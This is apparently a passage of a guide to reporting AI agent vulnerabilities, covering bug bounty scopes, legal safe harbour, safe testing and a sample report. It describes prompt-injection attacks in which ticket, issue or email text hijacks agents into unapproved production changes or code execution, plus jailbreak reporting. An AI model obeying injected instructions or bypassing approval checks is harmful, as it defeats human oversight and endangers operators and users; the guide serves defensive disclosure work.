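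OpenAI divides reports between two programmes. In *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI (2026) said that the new programme would accept problems that pose a meaningful risk of abuse or harm even if they do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers attacks in which outside text reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. OpenAI sets a minimum success rate for these attacks. The programme also covers other potentially harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the finder can show plausible and material harm.

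If a flaw lets users reach data or functions beyond their permissions, OpenAI wants the report sent to its older Security Bug Bounty. The assistant's unapproved change would fit both programmes, since outside text hijacked an agent and the agent exceeded its permissions. Someone who finds a similar flaw in an OpenAI product need not worry about which programme to choose, because OpenAI's staff may move reports between them. General jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks.

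Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* lists prompt injection as a vulnerability and rates it by its effect. If an attacker can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything, the flaw is Critical. If the user has to click on something, it is Important, the next level down. Microsoft has no separate category for safety flaws in agents. It assesses offensive or false content separately, without a severity rating.

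Under these rules, a click by the victim lowers the rating but does not disqualify the report. Microsoft might therefore treat a finding that relies on a misled employee's approval as more serious than it would be under the deployment assistant's policy, depending on whether Microsoft regarded the approval as a routine click or as informed consent.

How a company classifies a flaw can also change the reward. In the Copilot programme, Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for a critical code injection and only $8,000 for critical "inference manipulation", which includes prompt injection. A report that fits several categories earns the highest single award. Someone who used prompt injection to run code may therefore earn more by proving that the code ran and saying so in the report's title.

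Before the Copilot programme opened, Microsoft (2025) had extended its bounties to all its online services by default, including new ones from the day they are released. This removes many arguments about whether a product is covered, but not arguments about whether a finding has enough impact.

Anthropic gives jailbreaks more attention than most of its competitors do. Piao and colleagues place it among nine "active supporters", vendors that encourage AI reports and explain how they judge them, and note that it expanded its bounty to cover the safeguards around its models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe two jailbreak channels at Anthropic. One covers jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and is open only to accepted participants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The other covers jailbreaks that get the model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks.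 Anyone can use it without signing such an agreement, but it pays nothing. Neither channel is meant for reports of a failed approval step.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, was more restrictive as of August 2025, when the Edinburgh data ended. Piao and colleagues put it in a group of eight vendors that mention AI issues but direct reports of them to a channel outside the bounty programme, which pays no reward. GitHub explained one exclusion by saying it accepted "the low risk as a security/usability trade-off." Such classifications go out of date quickly. OpenAI was in the same group, but it now has a Safety Bug Bounty.

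A bounty's scope determines what a company will pay for, and a real vulnerability can fall outside it. Google's open-source programme is an extreme case. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that the programme has stopped accepting product vulnerability reports because invalid, AI-generated submissions overwhelmed the reviewers. Flaws in Google's open-source products are still vulnerabilities, even though the programme no longer accepts reports of them.

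Finders should soon have more precedents to consult. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company's main reward programme will automatically publish reports that are submitted on or after 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. Google does not say whether this includes reports to the AI programme.

### How vendors treat each type of flaw

Piao and colleagues counted 140 mentions of AI-specific flaws in the policies of the 48 vendors that discuss AI. The table shows how often the policies place each type in or out of scope. It omits seven mentions of miscellaneous flaws.

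| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| *Flaws that vendors define by the security goal they violate* | | |
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| System integrity | 5 | 1 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 |
| Authentication | 2 | 0 |
| Resource consumption | 1 | 1 |
| *Flaws that vendors define by the attack on the model* | | |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 |
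| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
| Inference (deducing what was in the training data) | 4 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors) | 4 | 1 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| *Flaws in what the model produces* | | |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Policy violations | 4 | 1 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

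Vendors accept flaws defined by the security goal they violate 91% of the time, but accept flaws in what the model produces only half the time. The counts are small, but the pattern is clear enough to influence how a finder describes a flaw. Someone could report the assistant's unapproved change as prompt injection, which four of the 48 policies exclude, or as an authorisation failure, which none exclude. Most of the policies do not mention authorisation at all, so the lack of exclusions does not mean that every vendor accepts such reports. Calling the flaw an authorisation failure is also more accurate, because the approval step failed and a model error could have caused the same change without prompt injection.

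Vendors give several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found that eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, as Asana did when it excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact." Seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the finding could not be reproduced, four said the risk was low, and two said they could not patch the flaw. Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks were that they affect only the user's own session and that a complete fix may not be feasible.

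Lack of impact is the best of these reasons for deciding that a finding is not a vulnerability, because the finder can answer it with evidence. Expected behaviour is a good reason only if the whole system is behaving as expected. One would largely expect a language model to follow instructions in a ticket, but not expect its harness to then change production without approval. Poor reproducibility is a reasonable objection to a report of a strange chatbot answer, but an attacker who can submit a hundred tickets needs only one to succeed. Difficulty of patching affects what the vendor can do about a flaw but does not make it harmless.

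Some vendors make exceptions for findings they would otherwise exclude. Piao and colleagues found that five of the nine active supporters would reconsider if the finder demonstrated harm, and four would if the finding was reproducible or came with a strong demonstration. Only seven of the 264 vendors in the study refused AI reports outright. One of them, the Brazilian bank Nubank, said its exclusion of applications based on language models was temporary.

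### Whether prompt injection alone is a vulnerability

OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection when the injection crosses no security boundary. The main argument for this rule is that prompt injection has no complete fix. In a post for the NCSC, David C explains why language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, calls indirect prompt injection "challenging to mitigate". If every successful injection were a vulnerability, every agent that reads outside text would have one permanently. Maintainers could not fully fix it, and an advisory would have no safe version to recommend.

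The harm also depends on what the agent is allowed to do, so the most useful fixes are to its token and its approval step. A report about either gives someone a specific task.

Piao and colleagues describe an outcome-oriented view of security that supports part of this argument. On this view, a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. Whether a finding is a vulnerability therefore depends on whether its result is harmful, regardless of the cause. A maintainer who closes a report just because it mentions "prompt injection" has not considered the result.

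Such a maintainer could easily miss an unsafe default. Google's coding tool Antigravity, in which AI agents write and run software, is an example. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* reported that the tool encouraged users to accept recommended settings that let the agent work with minimal oversight. Google warned users of the dangers when they first set it up. Mindgard, a security company, argued that a related warning was no real barrier, because users had to declare a project trusted before they could use any main feature. Mindgard has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but its reasoning holds, because people who must accept a risk to use a product at all have little choice.

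According to Willison, Google's page for bug hunters listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection in Antigravity as "known issues" that the company was working to fix, so reporting them earned no reward. This is better than calling them expected behaviour, because users can read the list and protect themselves. Willison advised giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, which reduces the damage if someone steals the credentials.

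The four questions also handle unsafe defaults poorly, because they compare software only with its own promises. Suppose the deployment assistant came with approval turned off and the manual said so. A ticket could change production on the first day without any documented guardrail failing. OpenClaw comes close to this, because its documentation says that commands run on the host without an approval prompt by default.

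Maintainers should treat such a default as a finding in its own right. They can ask whether an operator who accepted the recommended settings would be surprised by the result. If so, they should change the default or make the warning much harder to miss, even if they don't call the problem a vulnerability.

Steps that are each permitted can also be dangerous in combination. *Google fixes critical prompt injection flaw in “Antigravity”*, an April 2026 notice, describes an attack that combined the tool's permitted file-creation feature with a file-search function that did not check its input properly. Together they let injected instructions run code despite Strict Mode, the tool's restrictive security setting, until Google patched the flaw. A reviewer who considered only the injection or only the file creation could have closed the report as expected behaviour.

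The deployment assistant could be part of a chain of actions with no obvious bug. Suppose the assistant is allowed to save draft configurations to a shared folder without approval, since drafts have no effect, and a nightly job copies everything in that folder to the production servers, because engineers used to keep approved files there. Both actions are permitted, but together they make a change that nobody approved. The maintainers will see the flaw only if they compare the final state of the server with the promise in the policy. If the company set up the nightly job, it will have to do part of the repair.

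Maintainers can reasonably exclude reports of prompt injection alone if they apply that exclusion last. They should first check whether the result violated a guarantee the project made, then whether a default setting made the attack possible, and close the report only if neither is true.

### Where excluded reports can go

A finding that is not a vulnerability may still be useful. If the assistant keeps proposing to switch off login checks, the company can limit which tickets the assistant reads, and the model's developer can use the examples in training. If employees keep approving bad proposals, the maintainers may want to redesign the approval screen. The finder should ask the maintainers before posting examples in public, because a ticket that is harmless where changes need approval could do damage at a company that has switched approval off.

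Fewer channels accept reports about content. Microsoft takes them through its ordinary reporting portal, under "AI derived harm". Google prefers the feedback buttons in its products, and SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that a reward programme is not "the right format" for such issues. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found that users could label a response unsafe but could not describe the method behind it. They received no acknowledgement and had no way to track what happened next.

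Reporting by email can be just as unreliable. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes model issues from its bug bounty and gives an email address for reporting them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed that address a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. His evidence included redacted instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

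Bounties that accept jailbreaks often require participants to keep their findings confidential. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the weapons-related programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic use non-disclosure agreements that cover all of a participant's findings, and Anthropic's agreement applies even after a fix. Embargoes in coordinated disclosure, by contrast, normally end. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

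In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed changes that AI companies could make immediately. The companies would accept jailbreak reports all year, publish their criteria for judging severity, and routinely share jailbreak data and defences with each other. Their non-disclosure agreements would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected companies.

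The longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse modeled on CERT/CC. It would take in reports from outside researchers, grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish and pay them from a fund that the companies contribute to.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave both have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper's report went unanswered and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers. But their account of the existing channels is specific enough for others to check. The clearinghouse is less certain, because it would need money and cooperation from companies that may prefer to assess their own failures. Google objects that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some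 methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

A first version of the clearinghouse's intake exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that it is at an early stage and depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

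## Testing safely and writing the report

Maintainers usually want proof that a guardrail failed. For the deployment assistant, that proof is an unapproved change, but making one on a company's production servers could harm its customers and break the law. The assistant's software is open source, so a finder can build a small private copy of the system and make the change there.

### Proving a change on a private copy

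The test copy needs the same release of the assistant, the same model if possible, and a server that nobody depends on. The finder creates two test accounts, one for an invented customer and one for an employee who is allowed to approve changes. Nobody logs in to the employee account during the test, so it is clear that no one approved the change. The server token should give access only to the test server.

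Next, the finder chooses a harmless change to serve as a marker, such as raising the upload limit from 20 to 21 megabytes. The marker should be easy to recognise in the server's logs, easy to reverse, and something the approval step is meant to hold back. Adding a comment to a configuration file would be even safer, but a harness might let comments through by design, so the test would not show that the approval step had been bypassed.

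Before trying anything unusual, the finder submits an ordinary ticket asking for the higher limit and checks that the request waits for approval. Without this check, a mistake in setting up the copy could look like a flaw in the software. The finder then submits the test ticket, approves nothing, and compares the server's configuration before and after.

The finder does not need to switch off a login check as well, and can point out that the same harness code handles both settings. Under the assistant's model policy, researchers must stop once they have shown one harmless change. Read strictly, this would rule out the repeated attempts that the policy's evidence clause calls for, so the project should add that researchers may repeat the same change on their own installations.

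Since a private copy contains only invented data, the finder can keep its logs until the maintainers have confirmed the fix. If the assistant displays another customer's ticket during a test the company has agreed to, the finder should stop, tell the company, and keep only what it needs to identify the ticket. Portugal's law has a useful time limit for deleting such data. According to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026), it protects good-faith researchers who meet several conditions, including deleting any data within 10 days of the problem's resolution.

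Some people find a flaw without testing anything. A customer whose ordinary ticket changes a production server should write down the ticket number, the time and what she saw. She should not send a second ticket to check.

### A mirror repository and a retailer's app

Security researcher Adnan Khan tested a suspected flaw in the coding agent Cline's project on a mirror of its repository. As he explains in *Clinejection*, Cline's maintainers used an AI agent to sort issues, which anyone with a GitHub account could file, and gave it tools that could run commands. Khan suspected that text in an issue could make the agent run a stranger's code. In his mirror, he changed the workflow only to record more detailed logs, and he used his own API key, the credential used to identify and bill a model's user. The agent ran his code in every attempt.

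Khan reproduced only this first step. For the rest of the route, from the agent to the credentials used to publish Cline's releases, he relied on the project's public configuration and his own earlier research. This left part of his case unproven, but it meant he didn't have to steal a working credential. The danger was real, since an unknown person later used an exposed credential to publish an unauthorised release.

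The company Rein Security tested the live AI shopping assistant of a major retailer that it has not named. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, Rein identified the flaws on 12 March 2026 and reported them the next day. It ran the retailer's public app on a simulated Android phone and decrypted the traffic. Rein controlled the phone, but the assistant belonged to the retailer.

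Rein says that outside web content could steer the assistant, that the app's search field lacked the filtering applied to its main chat, and that the attack chain led to code running in the agent's backend. It also says it modified no production systems, accessed no user data beyond its own session and did not intentionally cause an outage. These are sensible limits, but outsiders cannot check whether Rein kept to them while the retailer is anonymous. Running code on another company's backend is a serious intrusion unless the owner has agreed. SecurityInfoWatch describes the work as independent research and mentions no permission from the retailer.

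Rein could have stopped once it had shown that the search field bypassed the filter, and asked the retailer for a test environment before trying to run code. The retailer might not have answered, though. Rein says the flaws were still unfixed when it published its findings on 16 July, and that it withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons.

The permission a finder needs depends on who owns each part of the system under test.

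| Kind of test | Permission needed | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| A private copy, with the model on the finder's own hardware | The software's licence | The released code has the flaw |
| A private copy that uses a hosted model or another online service | The licence, and terms of service that allow the test | The flaw also works with a model that companies actually use |
| The finder's own account on a company's live system | The company's written permission, or a policy that clearly allows the test | That company's installation has the flaw |
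| A live system that depends on other companies' services | The company's permission, and terms or consent from each service that allow the test | The flaw works across the whole system |

Khan's test fits the second row and Rein's fits the last. The retailer's backend passed requests from the app to a major cloud provider's AI search service, so even the retailer's permission might not have been enough. In similar cases, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires researchers who test risks involving MCP (the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools) to comply with the terms of service of any third parties.

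### What safe harbour covers

Companies have started writing safe harbour terms for AI research. HackerOne (2026), which hosts bug bounties and disclosure programmes for other organisations, introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The organisation also grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and supports researchers if third parties make claims over authorised work. These commitments apply only to AI systems the organisation owns or controls.

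HackerOne's older Gold Standard Safe Harbor, from 2022, covers research on conventional software, such as web applications and infrastructure. According to HackerOne's documentation, work such as probing a model's behaviour or bypassing its safety measures falls under the newer AI statement. New programmes receive the older statement by default but must opt in to the AI one. A flaw in the deployment assistant could fall under both, because the finder uses a ticket to steer a model and then shows that ordinary approval code has failed, so the finder should look for both statements on a programme's page.

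Adopting either statement doesn't change the programme's scope, so servers outside it remain off limits. HackerOne also says that an organisation should not decide by itself whether research was in good faith and may not withdraw safe harbour retroactively. Without these terms, a company embarrassed by a report could decide afterwards that the finder had broken a rule.

A promise of support against third-party claims does not stop third parties from making them. If the company that runs the deployment assistant adopted both statements, its promise would not bind its cloud host, the model's developer, a customer whose ticket the test exposed, or a prosecutor.

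A small project can borrow official wording for its own safe harbour promise. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io, reported in July that government agencies from the United States and Britain, with Dutch and Japanese partners, had published joint advice on disclosure programmes, including a model safe harbour clause. The clause protects researchers who make a good-faith effort to comply with the policy, so they can still be protected if they make an honest mistake.

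### The law in the United States and Britain

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under Department of Justice policy, updated in May 2022, federal prosecutors should decline a case under the Act if the evidence shows that the defendant carried out, and intended, good-faith security research. To qualify, someone must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn primarily to make such systems or their users safer. HackerOne uses the same definition.

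Under the policy, prosecutors also will not charge someone with exceeding authorised access just for breaking the terms of service of a website that is open to the public. They may bring a charge if that person enters someone else's account. Once a person has received and understood an unambiguous written demand from the owner to stop, the Department of Justice will treat any further access as unauthorised. A finder who gets such a demand should stop testing, even if they believe the company is wrong.

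These are instructions to prosecutors and give defendants no enforceable rights. They also don't affect civil claims, as Mondaq notes, so a company can still sue. In May 2026, *Policy Pulse* reported that the policy remained in force but did not bind courts or state law.

Copyright law can also affect a finder who has to bypass a technical lock to examine a program. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act has an exemption for good-faith security research, but it lapses unless someone petitions to renew it. The latest deadline for petitions was 24 August 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*.

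The same August issue covers an appeal court ruling on who is responsible when an AI agent accesses a computer. Amazon had won an order against the AI company Perplexity over its Comet browser, which can use websites on a person's behalf. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit set the order aside, holding that a user who directs an agent to a site is the one who accesses it. A finder who sends an AI agent to test another company's system should therefore expect to be held responsible for what the agent does. The ruling doesn't settle the deployment assistant's case, where a customer's ticket steers the company's own agent. It also applies only to the federal Act and its Californian counterpart.

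Britain offers researchers less protection. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* aims to secure computer material against unauthorised access or modification and has no statutory defence for good-faith research. In May 2026, the government announced it would reform the Act through a National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*.

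The planned defence may be too narrow to help most finders. People briefed on the proposals told The Record that it would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). Researchers would have to stop once they identified a vulnerability, before confirming it was real. The defence would apply only to British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which about 300 people currently hold. Accredited researchers would have to do the testing themselves, and the proposals did not address whether an AI agent's work would count.

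These details come from unnamed sources, and the Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. The bill had not appeared by 26 November 2026, when Martin (2026) reported in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* that the government expected to introduce it in 2027. For now, a finder in Britain should get written permission before testing anyone else's system.

Latvia has proposed a looser limit. Its draft safe harbour, published for comment in July 2026, would let researchers do what is necessary to identify, verify and report a vulnerability in systems run by essential service providers and similar organisations. They could therefore confirm that a flaw exists in a live system, which the British defence would not cover. But according to *Policy Pulse*, the draft's explanatory notes forbid them to exploit the flaw to verify its impact. Under either proposal, a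 private copy of the system would be the safer place to show a flaw's full effect.

### What the report must show

A maintainer who cannot recreate the finder's set-up may conclude there is no flaw. The report should therefore describe the set-up in enough detail to rebuild it, and include evidence that links the input to the change in the live system.

| What to include | Why the maintainers need it |
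|---|---|
| The software version, with the exact revision if known | The code may have changed since the test |
| The model and its version, with the date of the test | A later version of the model may respond differently |
| The settings, especially any that differ from the defaults | An operator may have deliberately switched off approval |
| The permissions of the ticket's author, the assistant and its token | They show who gained power they should not have, and how much |
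| The guardrail that should have applied | The maintainers can compare the result with a specific promise |
| The source of the input | An administrator may already have the right to make the change |
| The setting before and after | A model may claim to have made a change that never happened |
| Logs from the harness and the server, with matching times | They show the route of the request and whether anyone approved it |
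| The number of attempts and successes, including those of the control | They show how often to expect the result and help rule out a faulty set-up |

The 0DIN bug bounty offers a useful check on this evidence. Hall (2026), in *The Rise of Agentic App Violations*, uses the term "write violation" for an agent changing something that it should not be allowed to change. A report of one should answer five questions:

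1. What changed?
2. Why was the change unauthorised?
3. Which of the agent's capabilities made the change?
4. Does the change persist after the session ends?
5. Does it create a security or operational problem, or help a later attack?

Hall thinks a finder who can't identify the change probably doesn't have a strong finding yet. The question about capabilities helps the maintainers find the faulty code, because the assistant may have several ways to change a server and only one may skip approval. Persistence matters most when an agent has a memory. If a ticket changes the assistant's memory of who may approve requests, the effect could appear weeks later in somebody else's session.

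Hall also advises finders to name the boundary that failed instead of vaguely claiming that an agent was "jailbroken". A plain title such as "A customer's ticket can change server settings without approval" is far more informative to maintainers.

The finder should put the exact text of the test ticket in a separate, clearly labelled file and send it only through the private channel. The maintainers can then forward the main report without spreading a working attack. They may also use an AI agent to sort their incoming mail, and a test ticket pasted into the report could steer that agent. Before attaching logs, the finder should remove tokens and personal data.

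### How often the flaw must work

Because a model's responses vary, maintainers have to decide how often a finding must be reproducible. When outside text hijacks a user's agent, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The rule does not specify how many attempts a finder must make, and a few attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate.

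Statisticians can express the uncertainty with a Wilson interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For *s* successes in *n* attempts, let *p* = *s*/*n* and, for a 95% interval, *z* = 1.96. The two ends of the interval are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If a finder gets an unapproved change in 13 of 20 attempts, the observed rate is 65%, but the interval runs from about 43% to 82%, so the true rate could be below OpenAI's threshold. With 65 successes in 100 attempts, the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 55% to 74%, entirely above the threshold.

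Small tests therefore misclassify some flaws. If a programme required at least 10 successes in 20 attempts, a flaw with a true success rate of 40% would meet that threshold about a quarter of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would miss it about one time in eight. Even when every attempt succeeds, the report needs to state how many there were. Khan's agent ran his code in every attempt, but *Clinejection* does not give the total. Three successes in three attempts would be compatible with a true rate as low as 44%, whereas 20 in 20 would raise that lower limit to 84%.

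OpenAI has good reason to want reliable findings, since its staff must confirm each one before paying for it. But the success rate of a single attempt, *p*, understates the danger when an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts | Chance in 60 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
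|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 299 |

A flaw that works 5% of the time is far below OpenAI's threshold, but an attacker who submits 60 tickets has about a 95% chance of making an unapproved change. An attacker who can reach many victims may not need to retry, because the same flaw, tried once against each of 1,000 agents, would succeed against about 50.

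Real attempts are rarely independent. If a model responds to a ticket the same way every time, sending it again achieves nothing. But an attacker can reword the ticket after each failure, or test versions on a private copy of the system and submit only the one that works best. The company can make retries harder by limiting how many tickets each customer can submit, or by alerting staff to suspicious ones.

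For flaws like the assistant's, maintainers should accept one well-documented unapproved change as proof and use the success rate to plan their own tests. A maintainer who tries an attack with a 5% success rate 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it work, so closing the report as unreproducible at that point would be premature. If the finder supplies a recorded request from a successful attempt, the maintainer can use it to test the harness directly instead. Requiring a minimum success rate is easier to justify when an attacker has only one try and a failure would reveal the attack.

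### A sample report

The report below is an invented example that follows the assistant's model policy. It describes the failed check and keeps the ticket text in a private attachment.

> *Title.* A customer's ticket can change server settings without an employee's approval
>
> *Summary.* The deployment assistant's harness accepts some text from a customer's ticket as a record of approval. Anyone who can submit a ticket may therefore be able to change any setting that the assistant's token permits. I tested this only on my own installation, and changed only the upload limit.
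>
> *Promises that failed.* Under your security policy, no change reaches production until an authorised employee approves it, and nothing in a ticket can count as approval.
>
> *Versions and settings.* I used version 3.4.1 of the assistant, your latest release, on 2 November 2026. Approval was on for all changes, and I left every other setting at its default. The model was Example Model 5, through its developer's online service. The attached configuration file gives the exact model version.
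>
> *Permissions.* The tickets came from an ordinary customer account, which cannot change settings or approve requests. One employee account could approve requests, but nobody logged in to it during the tests. The assistant's token could change the configuration of one test server and nothing else.
>
> *Steps.*
>
> 1. Restore the assistant and the test server to a clean state, with the upload limit at 20 megabytes.
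> 2. Submit the ticket in the private attachment from the customer account.
> 3. Wait five minutes without approving anything.
> 4. Read the upload limit from the server's configuration.
>
> *Results.* The limit rose to 21 megabytes in 13 of 20 attempts (65%, with a 95% interval of about 43% to 82%). In the other seven, the request waited in the approval queue. I also submitted an ordinary ticket asking for the same change 20 times, and all 20 requests waited.
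>
> *Likely cause.* I sent a recorded request from one successful attempt directly to the harness, without the model. The harness applied it in all 10 attempts, so the fault appears to be in the harness.
>
> *Impact.* The new limit remained after I restarted the server, and the assistant raised no alert. The function that applies configuration changes made this change and also handles login settings, so an attacker might be able to switch off a login check. I did not test this.
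>
> *Evidence.* I have attached the configuration before and after each attempt, with logs from the harness and the server. The harness log lists each of the 13 requests as approved, without an employee's name. The server log records the matching change within two seconds. I have removed all tokens from the files.
>
> *Limits of the test.* I have not tried older releases, other models or any company's live system. I do not know whether anyone else has found this flaw.
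>
> *Suggested fix.* The harness could accept approvals only from the approval screen's own records, and ignore any that arrive with the model's request.
>
> *Data and next steps.* All the tickets and accounts were invented. I have not shared the details with anyone else, and will delete the logs and the test ticket within 10 days after you confirm a fix. I am willing to test the fix before you release it. Please reply through this private form.

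## Sending the report and dealing with silence

The sample report clearly goes to the project that maintains the deployment assistant, because its harness accepted text from a ticket as a record of approval. The choice is often harder, because several parties may have supplied parts of the agent and the finder must work out which one can fix the flaw.

### Finding who can fix the flaw

The tests that went into the report usually narrow the choice.

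| What the finder saw | Who can probably fix it |
|---|---|
| A recorded request, sent to the harness without the model, still changes the server | The harness's maintainer |
| The harness holds the request, but a plugin or connected tool makes the change anyway | The author of the tool |
| A default installation holds the request, but one company's installation does not | The company that configured it |
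| The approval step works, but the model keeps proposing harmful changes | The model's developer, through its safety or feedback channel |

A customer whose ordinary ticket changed a server can't run these tests. She should tell the company that runs the server, which can stop the assistant and has the logs to trace the change.

A study of email agents suggests that the model's developer is often the wrong place to send a report first, even when it is the best-known name involved. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested 63 applications in which an agent reads and manages a user's mailbox. Crafted emails that gave the agent a false account of the mailbox's condition hijacked all 63 applications with each of six models. The average number of attempts ranged from 1.4 to 2.4, depending on the model. In a separate controlled test, the team added a check that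 compared the email's claims with the mail server's records and the proposed action with the user's task, and none of 480 attacks succeeded. The team was testing its own defence against its own attack, so a determined attacker might do better, but the result suggests that the makers of the surrounding software can do more about this flaw than the makers of the models.

When several parties need the report, the finder should send it first to whoever can stop the live change soonest. The others need only the part they can act on. The finder should also tell each recipient who else has the details, so nobody publishes early by accident.

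### GitHub's private form

Under the assistant's model policy, finders should report flaws through a private form in its code repository. On GitHub, the form exists only if the maintainers have switched it on, and adding a SECURITY.md file does not switch it on. To use the form, the finder opens the repository's "Security and quality" tab and clicks "Report a vulnerability", according to GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability*. By default the form requires a summary, the details, a proof of concept and a statement of impact. It also has an optional box for declaring that AI helped to find the flaw or write the report.

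Submitting the form creates a proposed advisory that stays private. GitHub adds the finder to it as a collaborator and lists them for credit. The finder can open a temporary private copy of the code and start working on a fix, though only a maintainer can merge it.

To protect maintainers from spam, GitHub limits each person to five reports per repository in 24 hours. By default, a repository accepts ten in that time from everyone combined, apart from reporters the maintainers have marked as trusted. A burst of worthless reports could therefore block a serious one. In early 2026, OpenClaw received an average of almost 12 reports a day, which is above the default limit. Maintainers can raise the limit, and a finder who runs into it should email the project instead of waiting.

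A submitted report may also go unnoticed, even if the project offers the form. According to GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities*, maintainers hear about a private report immediately. But according to GitHub's *Configuring private vulnerability reporting for a repository*, administrators and security managers are notified only if they have notifications enabled and watch the repository for all activity or for security alerts. They get an email only if they have also chosen email notifications.

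If the form is missing, the finder should follow the security policy. If there is no policy either, GitHub recommends opening a public issue that asks for a security contact and contains no information about the flaw.

### When to bring in a coordinator

CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says a finder who cannot reach a vendor can either publish alone or ask a coordinator to keep trying. Finders can ask CERT/CC for help through its online Vulnerability Reporting Form. If CERT/CC accepts the case, it contacts the vendor and, where necessary, helps develop and test a patch, according to its guide *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. If the vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC tries to alert downstream vendors, whose products include the flawed software. It then sends the original vendor a reminder and publishes, by default 45 days after its first attempt at contact.

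For the deployment assistant, the most valuable part of coordination may be the warning to downstream vendors. If other companies have built products on its harness, the warning would let them switch off automatic changes while the project stayed silent. If the flaw is a mistake in one company's own settings, there are no downstream vendors to warn, so a coordinator mainly offers a better chance of reaching someone. CERT/CC does not accept every case, so the finder should keep trying to reach the vendor until CERT/CC agrees to take this one.

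### How FLARE-AI would route one report

People who find AI flaws often don't know where to report them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Their forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The team found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. Researchers told the team they often had to fill in many overlapping forms to inform everyone affected.

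Recipients also said they needed to know whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, because this affects how urgently they must act. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms include this question, so finders should volunteer the information everywhere else.

The team's own tool, FLARE-AI, begins with three questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
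3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

Anyone who answers "yes" to the last question gets guidance on the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other answers determine which questions appear next. The full form has up to 30 fields, six of which are required.

The tool then produces a report that other software can read. The finder can download it without sending it to anyone, and by default the tool keeps no copy. Or the finder can choose recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases, and the tool sends them all the same report. If the finder names an affected model, the tool suggests suitable recipients.

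Suppose the deployment assistant's approval code came from a library that several large AI companies also use. The finder could send one report to those companies and to CERT/CC, but would probably still have to contact the assistant's maintainers separately, because a small project is unlikely to be on the list. Until the embargo ends, the finder should not send the report to any database that publishes what it receives.

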